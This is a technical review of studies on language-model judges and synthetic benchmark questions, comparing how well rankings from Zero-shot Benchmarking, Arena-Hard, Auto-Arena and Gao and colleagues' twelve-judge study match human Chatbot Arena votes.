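Claude's questions rank first in three languages, though their lead in English and French is less than one pair. The size of the model writing the questions matters little. Qwen 3B is the worst judge in every language, but its questions work about as well as Qwen 72B's in Chinese, French and Korean, and are only about seven pairs worse in English. With Qwen 32B as the judge, Qwen 3B's Korean questions reach 0.885, which no other combination in Korean exceeds.

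This makes sense because a question only has to get different answers from good and bad systems, while the judge has to recognise which answer is better. A benchmark maker with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the judge first.

The exception is Llama's Korean questions, which produce rankings that agree poorly with the voters' ranking with every judge. Pairwise accuracy on them runs from 0.308 with Qwen 3B to 0.654 with Claude and Qwen 32B. Qwen 3B disagrees with the voters on most pairs of systems. The same judges do much better on the same systems with questions from any other generator, so the problem must be the questions. Pombal and colleagues note that Llama lags behind in Korean but do not say what is wrong with its questions.

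With Llama as the judge, pairwise accuracy in Korean is 0.551 on questions Llama generated and 0.808 on questions Claude generated. Someone who tested only Llama in both roles might well have attributed the low accuracy to the judge rather than to the questions.

Questions can also fail by being too easy. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini wrote a set on which every system scored close to 100%. The correlation between systems' scores on that set and on its human-written counterpart was only 0.28. A benchmark maker can catch this without human votes by checking whether the systems' scores differ. To find a failure like Llama's Korean set, they have to compare the questions with another generator's.

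### Judges and questions from the same family

Pombal and colleagues report that Qwen judges from 7B to 72B often do better on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, although Claude's are otherwise the best. With four such judges and five sets of Qwen questions, there are 20 comparisons per language. The Qwen questions give higher agreement in 11 of the 20 in English and 12 in Korean, but in only 5 in French and 2 in Chinese. Across all four languages, their agreement is higher in 30 comparisons, equal in 8 and lower in 42.

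Claude's English questions work better for most judges, so a fairer test compares how much each judge's result changes when Qwen's questions replace Claude's. In English, these four Qwen judges stay the same on average, while the Llama judge loses about 6 pairs and the Claude judge about 15. The Qwen judges therefore gain relative to the others in English. This pattern does not hold in Chinese, where the Claude judge loses less than they do, or in Korean, where the Llama judge gains slightly more.

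If sharing a family helped, a judge should do especially well on questions it wrote. In English, only Claude and Qwen 72B do best on their own questions, and about one of the seven judges would do so by chance.

The researchers suggest that a judge is more likely to give its verdict in the required format when the questions come from a model in its own family. Their table of formatting failures, as printed, does not support this. It shows almost no failures on questions by Claude or Llama, but failure rates of 0.31% to 1.34% on questions by Qwen. If the table is right, Qwen judges fail more often on Qwen's questions than on Claude's.

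The table's row and column labels may be swapped. If the rows are really the judges, Claude and Llama almost never fail, and the Qwen judges fail less often as they get larger, as one would expect. Qwen judges would also fail slightly less often on Qwen's questions, as the researchers say. For the 3B judge, the failure rate would be 1.34% on Claude's questions and about 0.8% on Qwen's.

Even then the explanation doesn't work. Fewer failures would help the 3B judge most, yet in English it agrees with voters better on Claude's questions than on any of the five Qwen sets. A difference of about half a percent of verdicts is also too small to change the order of many pairs of systems unless the failures mostly involve a few systems.

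A more serious concern is that judges may favour *systems* from their own model family. None of the 22 English systems comes from Anthropic, so Claude had none to favour. Six are Llama models and two are Qwen models, including Qwen2.5 72B, which graded its own answers when it served as judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. In *Re-Search* (2026), judges scored models from their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than other judges did.

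Such favouritism could have raised the open judges' agreement with voters. In English, voters ranked Athene-V2 (a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B) first, followed by Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. A judge that favours Qwen or Llama models would place some of these systems closer to where voters put them. Pombal and colleagues give individual ranks only for the Claude judge, so readers can't tell from the paper whether this happened. The tie between Llama and Claude as English judges is therefore less certain than the averages suggest.

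In a separate test with questions about images, Claude wrote the questions and judged the answers of 12 systems, including itself. It ranked itself fourth, while voters ranked it third.

### Direct scores did as well as comparisons

The grids all use direct scoring. On Claude's English questions, Pombal and colleagues also tried pairwise comparison.

| Judge and form of verdict | Pairwise accuracy | Pairs in the right order |
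|---|---|---|
| Claude, direct scoring | 0.853 | 197 |
| Claude, win rate against GPT-4o as the anchor | 0.827 | 191 |
| Claude, Arena-Hard's method with Claude's answers as the anchor | 0.844 | 195 |
| Llama, direct scoring | 0.836 | 193 |
| Llama, every system against every other | 0.814 | 188 |

Direct scoring does better with both judges, by two to six pairs. The Llama result is doubtful, however, because the main grid gives 0.818 for what seems to be the same set-up, in which Llama directly scores answers to Claude's questions. That is four pairs lower than the figure here and would reduce direct scoring's advantage to a single pair.

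In this experiment, direct scoring was no worse than comparisons. It took 11,000 verdicts, against 115,500 for a full round of comparisons with each pair judged in only one order. The researchers used Llama instead of Claude for the full round because of the cost. Direct scoring also lets a benchmark maker add a new system without choosing an anchor or running new comparisons. The experiment used only two judges and one set of questions, so it can't show whether weaker judges would do better with comparisons.

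### What later models change

The seven models in the grids all date from 2024, and some of the systems they ranked are older. In an October 2025 revision of the paper, Pombal and colleagues added one newer model, Llama 4 Maverick, as both question generator and judge. Compared with Llama 3.3 in both roles, it ordered 15 more pairs correctly in English, 4 more in French and 21 more in Korean, but 2 fewer in Chinese. The Korean failure was evidently due to one model rather than the method.

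No published study appears to have repeated the full grid with newer models and human votes, but later work has tested parts of it. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that ranks judges, replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer of its test conversations. The order of the 21 judges hardly changed, except for the place of whichever model had written the conversations. This fits the small differences between generators in the 2025 grids. But it also points to a risk that a model has an advantage on a test it wrote, which the English grid could not reveal because Claude was not among its systems.

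In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this risk with prompts from Zero-shot Benchmarking and three stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote a set of questions, answered all three sets and judged the answers. They then compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank it got from the other two. They had no human votes for this comparison, so a gap shows that a model disagreed with the other two, not necessarily that it was wrong.

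The gaps were large for translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. When scores were averaged over four such languages, each model ranked itself first. A smaller advantage remained when an independent scoring model replaced the judge, so part of the advantage came from the test texts alone. Each model's texts resembled one another, and choosing the most varied ones reduced the advantage.

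On chatbot questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed near-zero bias toward themselves, but GPT-4.1 placed itself about 0.2 ranks higher than the others did in both languages, almost exactly as much as in Bemba. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero overall, but 0.2 ranks is not negligible when there are only three systems to rank.

Other results differ by task. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models favour themselves when they write benchmarks, and proposed a remedy that uses about 30% more tokens. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), however, none of four model families came first on the test that one of its own models wrote. The task there is to find the part of a text that doesn't belong, so there is a right answer and style can matter less.

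The quality gap between the judge and the systems it ranks may matter more than any of this. Xu and colleagues' three models all ranked three weaker open systems on Bemba in the same order, but their rankings of one another differed much more. The main set-up of Zero-shot Benchmarking was closer to the easier case of ranking weaker systems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging open systems as small as 1 billion parameters. A benchmark for the leading models of late 2026 has to distinguish between systems about as capable as the judge, and the 2025 grids contain few such comparisons.

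## Varied test questions in Zero-shot Benchmarking, Arena-Hard and Auto-Arena

All seven data generators in the 2025 grids used the same template, so the grids show little about how the template affects agreement. Pombal and colleagues tested this separately by removing parts of the template, and concluded that the variety of questions matters more than their number. Arena-Hard and Auto-Arena also deliberately vary their questions, but their main experiments don't test the effect of variety separately.

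### Removing attributes from the template

For each question, the template gives the data generator one value from each of several lists, which Pombal and colleagues published. There are about 80 topics, from real estate to the city of Lisbon, and most have seven subtopics. The other lists contain five levels of difficulty, 18 styles, 12 kinds of writer, four levels of writing skill and four lengths. These five lists allow 17,280 combinations, and the 569 pairs of topic and subtopic bring the total to 9,832,320.

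The experiment had four settings, each with 100, 250 and 500 English questions:

- The barest template named only a topic.
- The second added a subtopic.
- The third added difficulty, style, writer, writing skill and length.
- The fourth also supplied a reference answer, written by the data generator.

Adding attributes raised pairwise accuracy by up to about 6 points, or about 14 of the 231 pairs of systems. The number of questions mattered less. Agreement rose steeply over the first 100 questions, but going from 100 to 500 added only about 2.5 points, or six pairs.

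Pombal and colleagues seem to have made one set of questions per setting, so luck could account for some of the gain. The three wordings of the full template had a standard deviation of about two pairs, which suggests a standard deviation of about three pairs for the gap between two single sets. The gap of 14 pairs is nearly five times that. However, a standard deviation calculated from three values is very uncertain. Allowing for this, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty, and somewhat more often if it is the largest of several gaps. The gain from more attributes is probably real, but it could be a good deal smaller or larger than 6 points.

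It is also unclear why the attributes helped. They may stop the data generator from writing similar questions. A set of 500 questions has about six per topic, and in the barest setting all six come from an identical prompt. At worst, the six would be so alike that the set was only as informative as about 80 independent questions. But with the full template, 100 questions did only about 2.5 points worse than 500, so a set equivalent to 80 should not do much worse than that. Repetition within topics therefore probably explains no more than half of the gain. Repetition across topics could explain more, for instance if the generator writes questions about the "future implications" of everything.

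Question difficulty may explain some of the rest. Without instructions, the data generator chooses the difficulty itself. The full template asks for each level about equally often, so about 40% of the questions are meant to be "very hard" or "arguably impossible to answer", and 21% are meant to be easy. This mix suits a ranking of systems that differ widely in ability, since easy questions can separate the weak systems from each other and hard questions can do the same for the strong ones.

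The attributes also make the questions more like what people type into a chatbot. About a quarter are worded as if by someone who writes badly, and others as if by a child or someone in a hurry.

The third setting introduced difficulty, style and writer together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding a subtopic is a cleaner test of variety, because it mostly spreads the questions out. But Pombal and colleagues plot the results without giving a number for each setting, and they don't say how much of the gain came from subtopics. A better test would fix the difficulty and the writer, change only the number of topics, and make several sets of questions for each number of topics.

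The effect of size is easier to interpret, because adding questions from the same template only reduces random error. Increasing the number of questions fivefold, to 500, corrected only about six reversed pairs and left 33. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from something else, such as the judge's bias, the choice of topics or uncertainty in the human ranking. Another thousand questions from that template would probably help very little.

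Reference answers made only a marginal difference. When Claude graded its own English reference answers from 1 to 6, it gave 7% of them a 6 and 89% a 5. In the main set-up, the same model writes the reference answer and acts as the judge, so the answer probably adds little that the judge couldn't work out itself. A weak judge might gain more from a strong model's reference answers, but the experiment doesn't cover that case.

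Variety can also come from outside the template. In their image benchmark, Pombal and colleagues based each question on a different photograph, drawn at random from an existing collection, and used no attributes. The benchmark ordered 57 of 66 pairs of systems as voters did, a pairwise accuracy of 0.864.

In *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to write sentences for a test of text simplification. They combined 20 fields of knowledge with 750 unrelated nouns, such as architecture with "grocery", which pushes the data generator away from its usual sentences. But their results can't show whether variety brings a ranking closer to people's, because they treated the ranking of models by size as correct and checked it against human ratings on only 20 sentences.

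### Synthetic questions against real ones

Pombal and colleagues also compared their synthetic questions with the Arena-Hard questions, using the same judge and 1-to-6 scale for both. For Chinese, French and Korean, they used a machine translation of Arena-Hard. They also compared both sets of questions with rankings from standard tests, such as multiple-choice exams, which need no AI judge. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

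| | English | Chinese | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions | 0.857 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard questions | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.923 |
| Standard tests, by average score | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.758 | 0.795 |
| Standard tests, by average rank | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.821 |
| Number of pairs | 231 | 231 | 66 | 78 |

Arena-Hard does better by 11 pairs in English, 15 in Chinese and 6 in Korean. In French, the synthetic questions do better by one pair. That lead depends on the template's wording, since the synthetic questions average 0.828 over the three versions, slightly below Arena-Hard.

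Arena-Hard has an advantage in this comparison because its questions come from Chatbot Arena, which also supplies the human ranking. Pombal and colleagues therefore treat its result as an upper bound. If some systems are especially good at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, a test built from those questions will reflect that, but one built from generated questions may not.

Claude's synthetic questions differ a lot from Arena-Hard's. When Llama 3.3 sorted both sets by type of task, 420 of the 500 synthetic English questions asked for advice, brainstorming or creative writing, compared with 118 in Arena-Hard. Coding is missing even though the template lists "software development" and "game development" as subtopics. The template tells the generator to write open-ended, thought-provoking prompts, and a request to fix a bug doesn't fit that description. As a result, the questions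 cover a narrow range of tasks despite nearly ten million possible combinations of attributes. An attribute for the type of task would be easy to add and would test variety better than adding another style to the existing 18.

Natural wording does not seem to explain Arena-Hard's lead. The Chinese questions are machine translations of English prompts, yet the rankings they produce match those of Chinese-language voters almost as well as rankings from the English originals match those of English-language voters.

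Pombal and colleagues also tested translation. The human ranking came from professional translators, who had rated the systems on a fixed set of texts. Automatic measures applied to those texts ordered 116 to 119 of 143 pairs of systems correctly, while an AI judge using synthetic texts ordered 113 correctly. The synthetic benchmark was again at a disadvantage, because the automatic measures used the same texts as the human ranking.

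The standard tests compare better with the synthetic benchmark than the paper's abstract suggests. The synthetic benchmark beats them in all four languages if each system's test scores are averaged, as is usual. But if each system's *ranks* on the tests are averaged instead, the standard tests order 205 pairs of systems correctly in English, against 198 for the synthetic benchmark, and lead by four pairs in Chinese. The English ranking combines five tests, which cover reasoning, general knowledge, instruction-following, graduate-level science and solving puzzles in stories. The best of these orders 196 pairs correctly on its own, so combining different kinds of test gained nine pairs without using a judge.

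### How Arena-Hard selects its questions

The questions in Arena-Hard are real, but they are far from a random sample. Li and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and prompts in languages other than English. They then selected questions in four steps:

1. **Grouping by topic.** An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts of similar meaning. A clustering program grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics.
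2. **Scoring.** GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and relevance to the real world.
3. **Filtering.** The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. More than 500 topics remained.
4. **Sampling.** They picked 250 of these topics at random and took two prompts from each.

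The filter is strict. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored, only 18% got at least six of the seven points, and 0.2% got all seven. The prompt "Yo, what up my brother" scores zero, and a question about who was US president in 1975 scores four.

Taking only two prompts per topic limits repetition. If results within a topic have a correlation of 0.3, 500 questions chosen this way give about as much information as 385 independent ones, compared with 135 for ten questions on each of 50 topics. But the topics are narrow, and the criteria favour technical ones, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the set leans strongly towards programming even though it covers hundreds of topics.

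### Measuring whether a benchmark can tell systems apart

Rank correlations don't account for how certain a benchmark's ordering of each pair of systems is, so Li and colleagues introduced measures that do. They redrew the judge's verdicts at random 100 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every system's score each time. The spread of these scores gives a 95% confidence interval for each system. *Separability* is the share of pairs whose intervals don't overlap.

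Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 pairs formed by 20 leading systems of April 2024, a separability of 87.4%. The human votes separated 85.8% of the pairs, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. High separability is not evidence that the order is right, since a biased judge can clearly separate two models but put them in the wrong order.

The second measure, *confidence agreement*, also accounts for order. If the benchmark and the human ranking both separate a pair of models, the pair scores 1 when they agree on the order and −1 when they disagree. All other pairs score 0. The final score is the average, taken over all pairs according to Li and colleagues. Arena-Hard scored 90.9% and MT-Bench 26.6%.

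The first of these figures is impossible under that definition. Pairs that the human votes don't separate score 0, so no benchmark could exceed 85.8%. The researchers probably averaged over only the pairs that the human votes separate. The paper's second comparison, against human votes adjusted for style, supports this. Its four scores are 98.6%, 94.4%, 83.8% and 30.3%, which match 140, 134, 119 and 43 out of 142 pairs.

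The last of these scores is MT-Bench's, and 43 is also the number of pairs it separates. Its score is therefore probably low because it couldn't separate most of the systems, not because it made confident mistakes. This weakness barely shows in Spearman's rho, which is 0.899 for MT-Bench and 0.932 for Arena-Hard.

A third measure, the Brier score, penalises misplaced confidence. The benchmark gives a probability that one system is better than another, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the true result (1 if the system is better, 0 if it is not). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. Lower is better, and Arena-Hard averaged 0.069 compared with 0.09 for MT-Bench.

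All these figures also depend on which human votes the researchers use. Against all English votes, Arena-Hard's Kendall's tau was 0.80, equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 0.90. Against votes on hard English prompts, tau was 0.874 and pairwise accuracy was 0.937. Arena-Hard's ranking therefore matched people's on seven more of the 190 model pairs, although the test questions and the judge's verdicts were the same. The 98.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a still more favourable comparison, which uses votes on hard prompts and adjusts both rankings for style.

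### Selected questions against random ones

Li and colleagues tested their selection method by comparing Arena-Hard with two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena. They repeated the test with 250 selected and 250 random prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge throughout. The scores for Arena-Hard differ from those above because the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order.

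| Questions | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 80.5% | 84.2% | 0.947 |
| Chatbot Arena, first random set | 74.7% | 57.5% | 0.647 |
| Chatbot Arena, second random set | 76.3% | 66.1% | 0.725 |
| WildChat, selected | 86.7% | 88.6% | 0.915 |
| WildChat, random | 75.6% | 36.4% | 0.455 |

The random Arena prompts produced much worse rankings than selected prompts from WildChat, where nobody votes. This happened even though the Arena prompts are real, come from the platform that supplies the human ranking, and on average have the same mix of topics as the voters' prompts. So coming from the voters' platform is neither necessary nor sufficient for high agreement. Arena-Hard's advantage over synthetic questions may therefore owe as much to how its prompts were selected as to where they came from.

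The random sets separate nearly as many pairs as Arena-Hard but put more of them in the wrong order, so random error doesn't explain the poor result. A likely reason is that most answers to easy prompts are adequate, so the judge chooses between them by secondary features such as length, and its preferences on these differ from people's.

But Li and colleagues changed two things at once. Their method selects harder prompts and also spreads them evenly over topics, whereas popular topics recur in a random sample. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of variety. To do that, they would also need to test a set of hard prompts chosen without regard to topic, and an evenly spread set chosen without regard to difficulty.

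A smaller test suggests that the difficulty of the prompts matters. The researchers sampled 50 prompts at each quality score and compared three pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The judge's verdicts separated the models in each pair more clearly as the score rose. This test didn't spread the prompts evenly over topics, so the effect comes from the kind of prompt.

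The two random Arena sets came from the same pool and had the same judge, but their confidence agreement differs by 8.6 points and their rho by 0.08, so results from a single set depend partly on which questions were drawn. Differences between single sets of synthetic questions, including those in the test of attributes, may also be partly due to chance.

The model that selects the prompts seems to matter little. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo in the scoring step, the estimated cost fell from $500 to $45, and the resulting prompt set had the same rho as Arena-Hard (0.964) on ten systems. Zero-shot Benchmarking similarly found that a modest model can write useful questions. In both cases, the instructions for choosing or writing questions may matter more than the model that follows them.

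### The same questions with other judges

Li and colleagues also kept the Arena-Hard questions fixed and changed the judge.

| Judge | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 0.952 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 0.770 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 65.6% | 0.705 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini combined | 89.5% | 91.5% | 0.965 |

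A poor judge lowers agreement with people's ranking even when the questions are good. Switching judges changed rho by up to 0.25, about as much as replacing selected Arena questions with random ones. Llama 3 70B, the only open judge, did worst, but Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading closed models of the time, was not much better.

GPT-4 Turbo both selected the questions and acted as the main judge, which could have favoured it. Any advantage was probably small, since Gemini reached a slightly higher rho on the same questions.

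Combining the two best judges improved every measure in the table and changed how particular model families ranked. GPT-4 Turbo alone placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 ranks higher than voters did, and Claude models 1.0 rank lower. The paper gives 0.8 for Claude, but its table lists only four Claude models, with shifts of 0, −1, −2 and −1, which average −1.0. With both judges, OpenAI models ranked an average of 0.4 places too low and Claude models 0.5 too high (the paper gives 0.4). The bias reversed and became smaller, though with so few models a single misplaced one can account for most of it.

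Varied questions also don't remove the judge's preference for detailed answers, because that preference applies to every topic. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. When Li and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7.

### Auto-Arena: questions that grow out of a debate

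A fixed list of questions can be too easy for some pairs of systems and too hard for others. In the benchmark of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Auto-Arena*, the systems therefore question each other. A language model first writes questions in eight categories, including roleplay, coding and the humanities. Two systems then debate each question in three rounds:

1. The first system answers. The second criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, which the first has to answer.
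2. The two systems exchange roles.
3. Each criticises the other's earlier answers and asks another question.

Five AI judges read the debate, give their verdicts, read one another's reasons and vote again. They are the five highest-ranked models at that point in the tournament, excluding the two debaters and other models from their families. At the start, the ranking is based on scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Because the judges are selected using the benchmark's own ranking, an early mistake could affect later verdicts.

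Paired systems debated 40 questions, five per category. To save money, each of the first nine systems met only four opponents of similar rank, so only 18 of the 36 possible pairs debated. A Bradley-Terry model turned the results into scores. Spearman's rho with the English Chatbot Arena ranking was 0.917 for these nine systems and 0.921 after the researchers added six more.

Zhao and colleagues report that this beats every benchmark they compared it with, but the comparison is doubtful. They give Arena-Hard a rho of 0.857 on the nine systems. With nine systems and no ties, rho can be 0.850 or 0.867 but nothing in between, so the figure probably comes from a different number of systems. On the 15 systems, Arena-Hard's rho drops to 0.454. They don't explain the drop in the main text, and the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.93 that Li and colleagues found on 20 systems.

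The ablations removed one stage at a time, on the nine systems only.

| Version | Spearman's rho | Sum of squared rank differences |
|---|---|---|
| Full Auto-Arena | 0.917 | 10 |
| Without discussion among judges | 0.883 | 14 |
| Without debates | 0.867 | 16 |

The last column, calculated from the formula for rho, shows how small the effects are. Moving one system by two places in a perfect ranking would produce a sum of squared rank differences of 6, which equals the difference between the full version and the one without debates. The ablations are consistent with both stages helping, but a repeat with new questions could easily reverse the result.

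Debates may help by making easy questions harder. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku both answered a question about infinite series correctly, and the judges called it a tie until the follow-up questions led them to prefer GPT-4 Turbo. But a debate also gives the judges more text and a wider range of questions, and it tests skill at criticism, which Arena's voters don't see. Removing the debates removes all of these at once, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of variety either. A simpler control would replace the debate with several independent questions for each system, keeping the total length the same.

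Two judges agreed 53% of the time without discussion and 64% with it, close to the 67% for human raters on MT-Bench. But judges who have read one another's arguments would probably agree more often even if their verdicts didn't improve. The rise in rho from 0.883 to 0.917 is better evidence that discussion helps, and is equivalent to putting two pairs of neighbouring systems in the right order.

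## Twelve judges on two question sets: the study by Gao and colleagues

The Arena-Hard experiments changed either the questions or the judge, so they can't show whether better questions help some judges more than others. Gao and colleagues varied both, along with the form of the verdict and the rule for turning verdicts into a ranking. They found that an open judge, Llama 3.1 70B, can rank systems about as well as GPT-4 Turbo if it compares answers in pairs. They recommend Arena-Hard's questions, and their tables mostly support this. They also recommend pairwise comparison for weaker judges, but it helps some of those judges and harms others.

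### Eighteen systems, twelve judges

The 18 systems range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to small open models such as Starling 7B, and they form 153 pairs. The human ranking is Chatbot Arena's from 30 July 2024. The researchers reused published answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard, which a filter had selected for difficulty, and the 805 in AlpacaEval, which come from existing collections of instructions.

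Four of the judges are closed models from OpenAI. The other eight are open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B were also among the systems being judged, so each judged its own answers.

The judges gave verdicts in three forms:

- In direct scoring, the judge graded one answer from 0 to 9. The researchers didn't use the digit it produced. They averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a score could be 7.3.
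- In plain pairwise comparison, the judge picked the better of two answers and could not call a tie.
- In five-grade comparison, the judge could call a tie or rate one answer slightly or significantly better. A significant win then counted as six wins, a slight one as two, and a tie as one win for each system.

All three prompts forbade any explanation. If a judge didn't answer in the required format, the researchers assigned a random verdict. A small judge's low agreement may therefore partly come from a failure to follow instructions.

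### Judges of equal size can differ widely

The table gives Spearman's rho between each judge's ranking and the human ranking. For these figures, each judge compared every pair of systems, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the plain wins and losses into a ranking.

| Judge | Access | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | closed | 0.911 | 0.938 |
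| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 0.486 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 0.682 | 0.810 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | open | 0.525 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 0.635 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 0.492 | 0.664 |
| GLM-4 9B | open | 0.276 | 0.637 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | open | 0.255 | 0.408 |
| Llama 2 7B | open | −0.129 | 0.284 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | open | 0.148 | 0.276 |

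The top three judges are practically tied. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo orders 141 of the 153 pairs as voters did, compared with 139 for Llama 3.1 70B and 138 for GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that Llama cost $0.05 per million tokens, against $5 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the Llama estimate covers only electricity, not hardware.

Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70B judge does much better than the 8B one on both sets. Across families, size predicts performance poorly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost the same size, but their rhos on AlpacaEval differ by more than 0.4. (The paper gives Qwen's rho as 0.486 in one table and 0.459 in another.) Llama orders 135 pairs of systems correctly, and Qwen about 101. Among the five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rho on Arena-Hard ranges from 0.276 to 0.666.

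Training could explain some of the difference between Llama and Qwen. The paper's appendix gives the Llama judge the name of the version that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, and the Qwen judge the name of the trained version. The Llama name may just be shorthand, and it would be surprising if the untrained model were the better judge.

Gao and colleagues write that the order of the judges is nearly the same on both question sets, with a correlation of 0.98. But the ranks they print give a correlation of 0.895, and their chart of correlations shows 0.90. Qwen, which is eighth on AlpacaEval and fourth on Arena-Hard, causes more than half of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation would be 0.95. For most judges, the result on one set is a good guide to the result on the other, but it would have been misleading for Qwen.

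### Better questions help, but not with every form of verdict

All 12 judges agree better with voters on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval when they use plain pairwise comparison. Rho rises by an average of 0.04 for the top three judges and 0.22 for the other nine, so better questions improve agreement more for weaker judges.

However, strong judges have little room to improve. On average, the top three close 39% of the gap to a perfect rho of 1, and the rest close 36%. The weaker judges vary a lot, from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 69% for Qwen. Good questions also don't replace a good judge, since GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval still has a higher rho than Qwen on Arena-Hard.

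This result helps to show whether Arena-Hard agrees more closely with voters because of its questions or its five-grade verdicts. The questions improve agreement when the form of verdict stays the same. Replacing plain wins and losses with five grades usually reduces agreement, lowering rho in 20 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set. On AlpacaEval, rho falls from 0.884 to 0.662 with GPT-4o as the judge and from 0.901 to 0.503 with Llama 3.1 70B. The main exception is Qwen on Arena-Hard, where rho rises from 0.841 to 0.924.

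Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with the more complex instructions. The counting rule may also contribute, since one "significantly better" verdict outweighs two "slightly better" verdicts for the other side. A judge that gives "significantly better" too freely to answers in a certain style can therefore move a system a long way in the ranking.

The paper reports 144 combinations of judge, form of verdict and aggregation rule for each question set. Agreement is lower on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval in 24 of them, so the claim that Arena-Hard always gives higher agreement is too strong. Sixteen of those 24 use direct scores. For example, when the researchers converted Llama 3.1 70B's direct scores into wins and losses, rho was 0.884 on AlpacaEval and 0.721 on Arena-Hard. Agreement is never lower on Arena-Hard when the judge is GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o mini.

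### Which judges need comparisons

The next table shows rho for averaged direct scores, for direct scores converted into wins (the model with the higher score wins each question), and for true pairwise comparison.

| Judge | AlpacaEval: averaged | AlpacaEval: converted | AlpacaEval: pairwise | Arena-Hard: averaged | Arena-Hard: converted | Arena-Hard: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.884 | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
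| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.870 | 0.845 | 0.682 | 0.917 | 0.882 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.858 | 0.810 | 0.486 | 0.866 | 0.674 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.560 | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.686 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.205 | 0.476 | 0.525 | 0.674 | 0.269 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.298 | 0.635 | 0.174 | 0.523 | 0.666 |

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on Arena-Hard, switching from averaged scores to pairwise comparison raises the number of correctly ordered pairs from 113 to 139. With GPT-4o, the same switch lowers it from 143 to 138, so testing only GPT-4o would suggest that the form of verdict hardly matters.

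Gao and colleagues found that the smaller open judges gave most answers nearly the same score. Averages of such scores depend heavily on the few questions where the judge's scores differ widely, while converting the scores into wins gives every question equal weight.

This explanation fits the AlpacaEval results, where conversion helps seven of the eight open judges. It fits Arena-Hard less well, since conversion helps only three of the eight there and Mixtral falls from 0.674 to 0.269. Llama 3.1 70B gains only 0.035 from conversion but another 0.213 from judging the answers side by side. On hard questions, a judge probably detects an error more easily beside a better answer.

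Two weaker judges, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini, do better with averaged scores than with pairwise comparison on both question sets, and the difference is large on AlpacaEval. The choice of method can also reverse the order of the two big open judges. On AlpacaEval, Llama beats Qwen by 0.901 to 0.486 with pairwise comparison, but Qwen beats Llama by 0.858 to 0.560 with averaged scores. If each judge uses the method that suits it best, the gap shrinks to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and 0.01 on Arena-Hard. Choosing the method after seeing the results makes both judges look better than they should, but a benchmark maker could choose it in advance by testing on a small set of systems with known human ranks.

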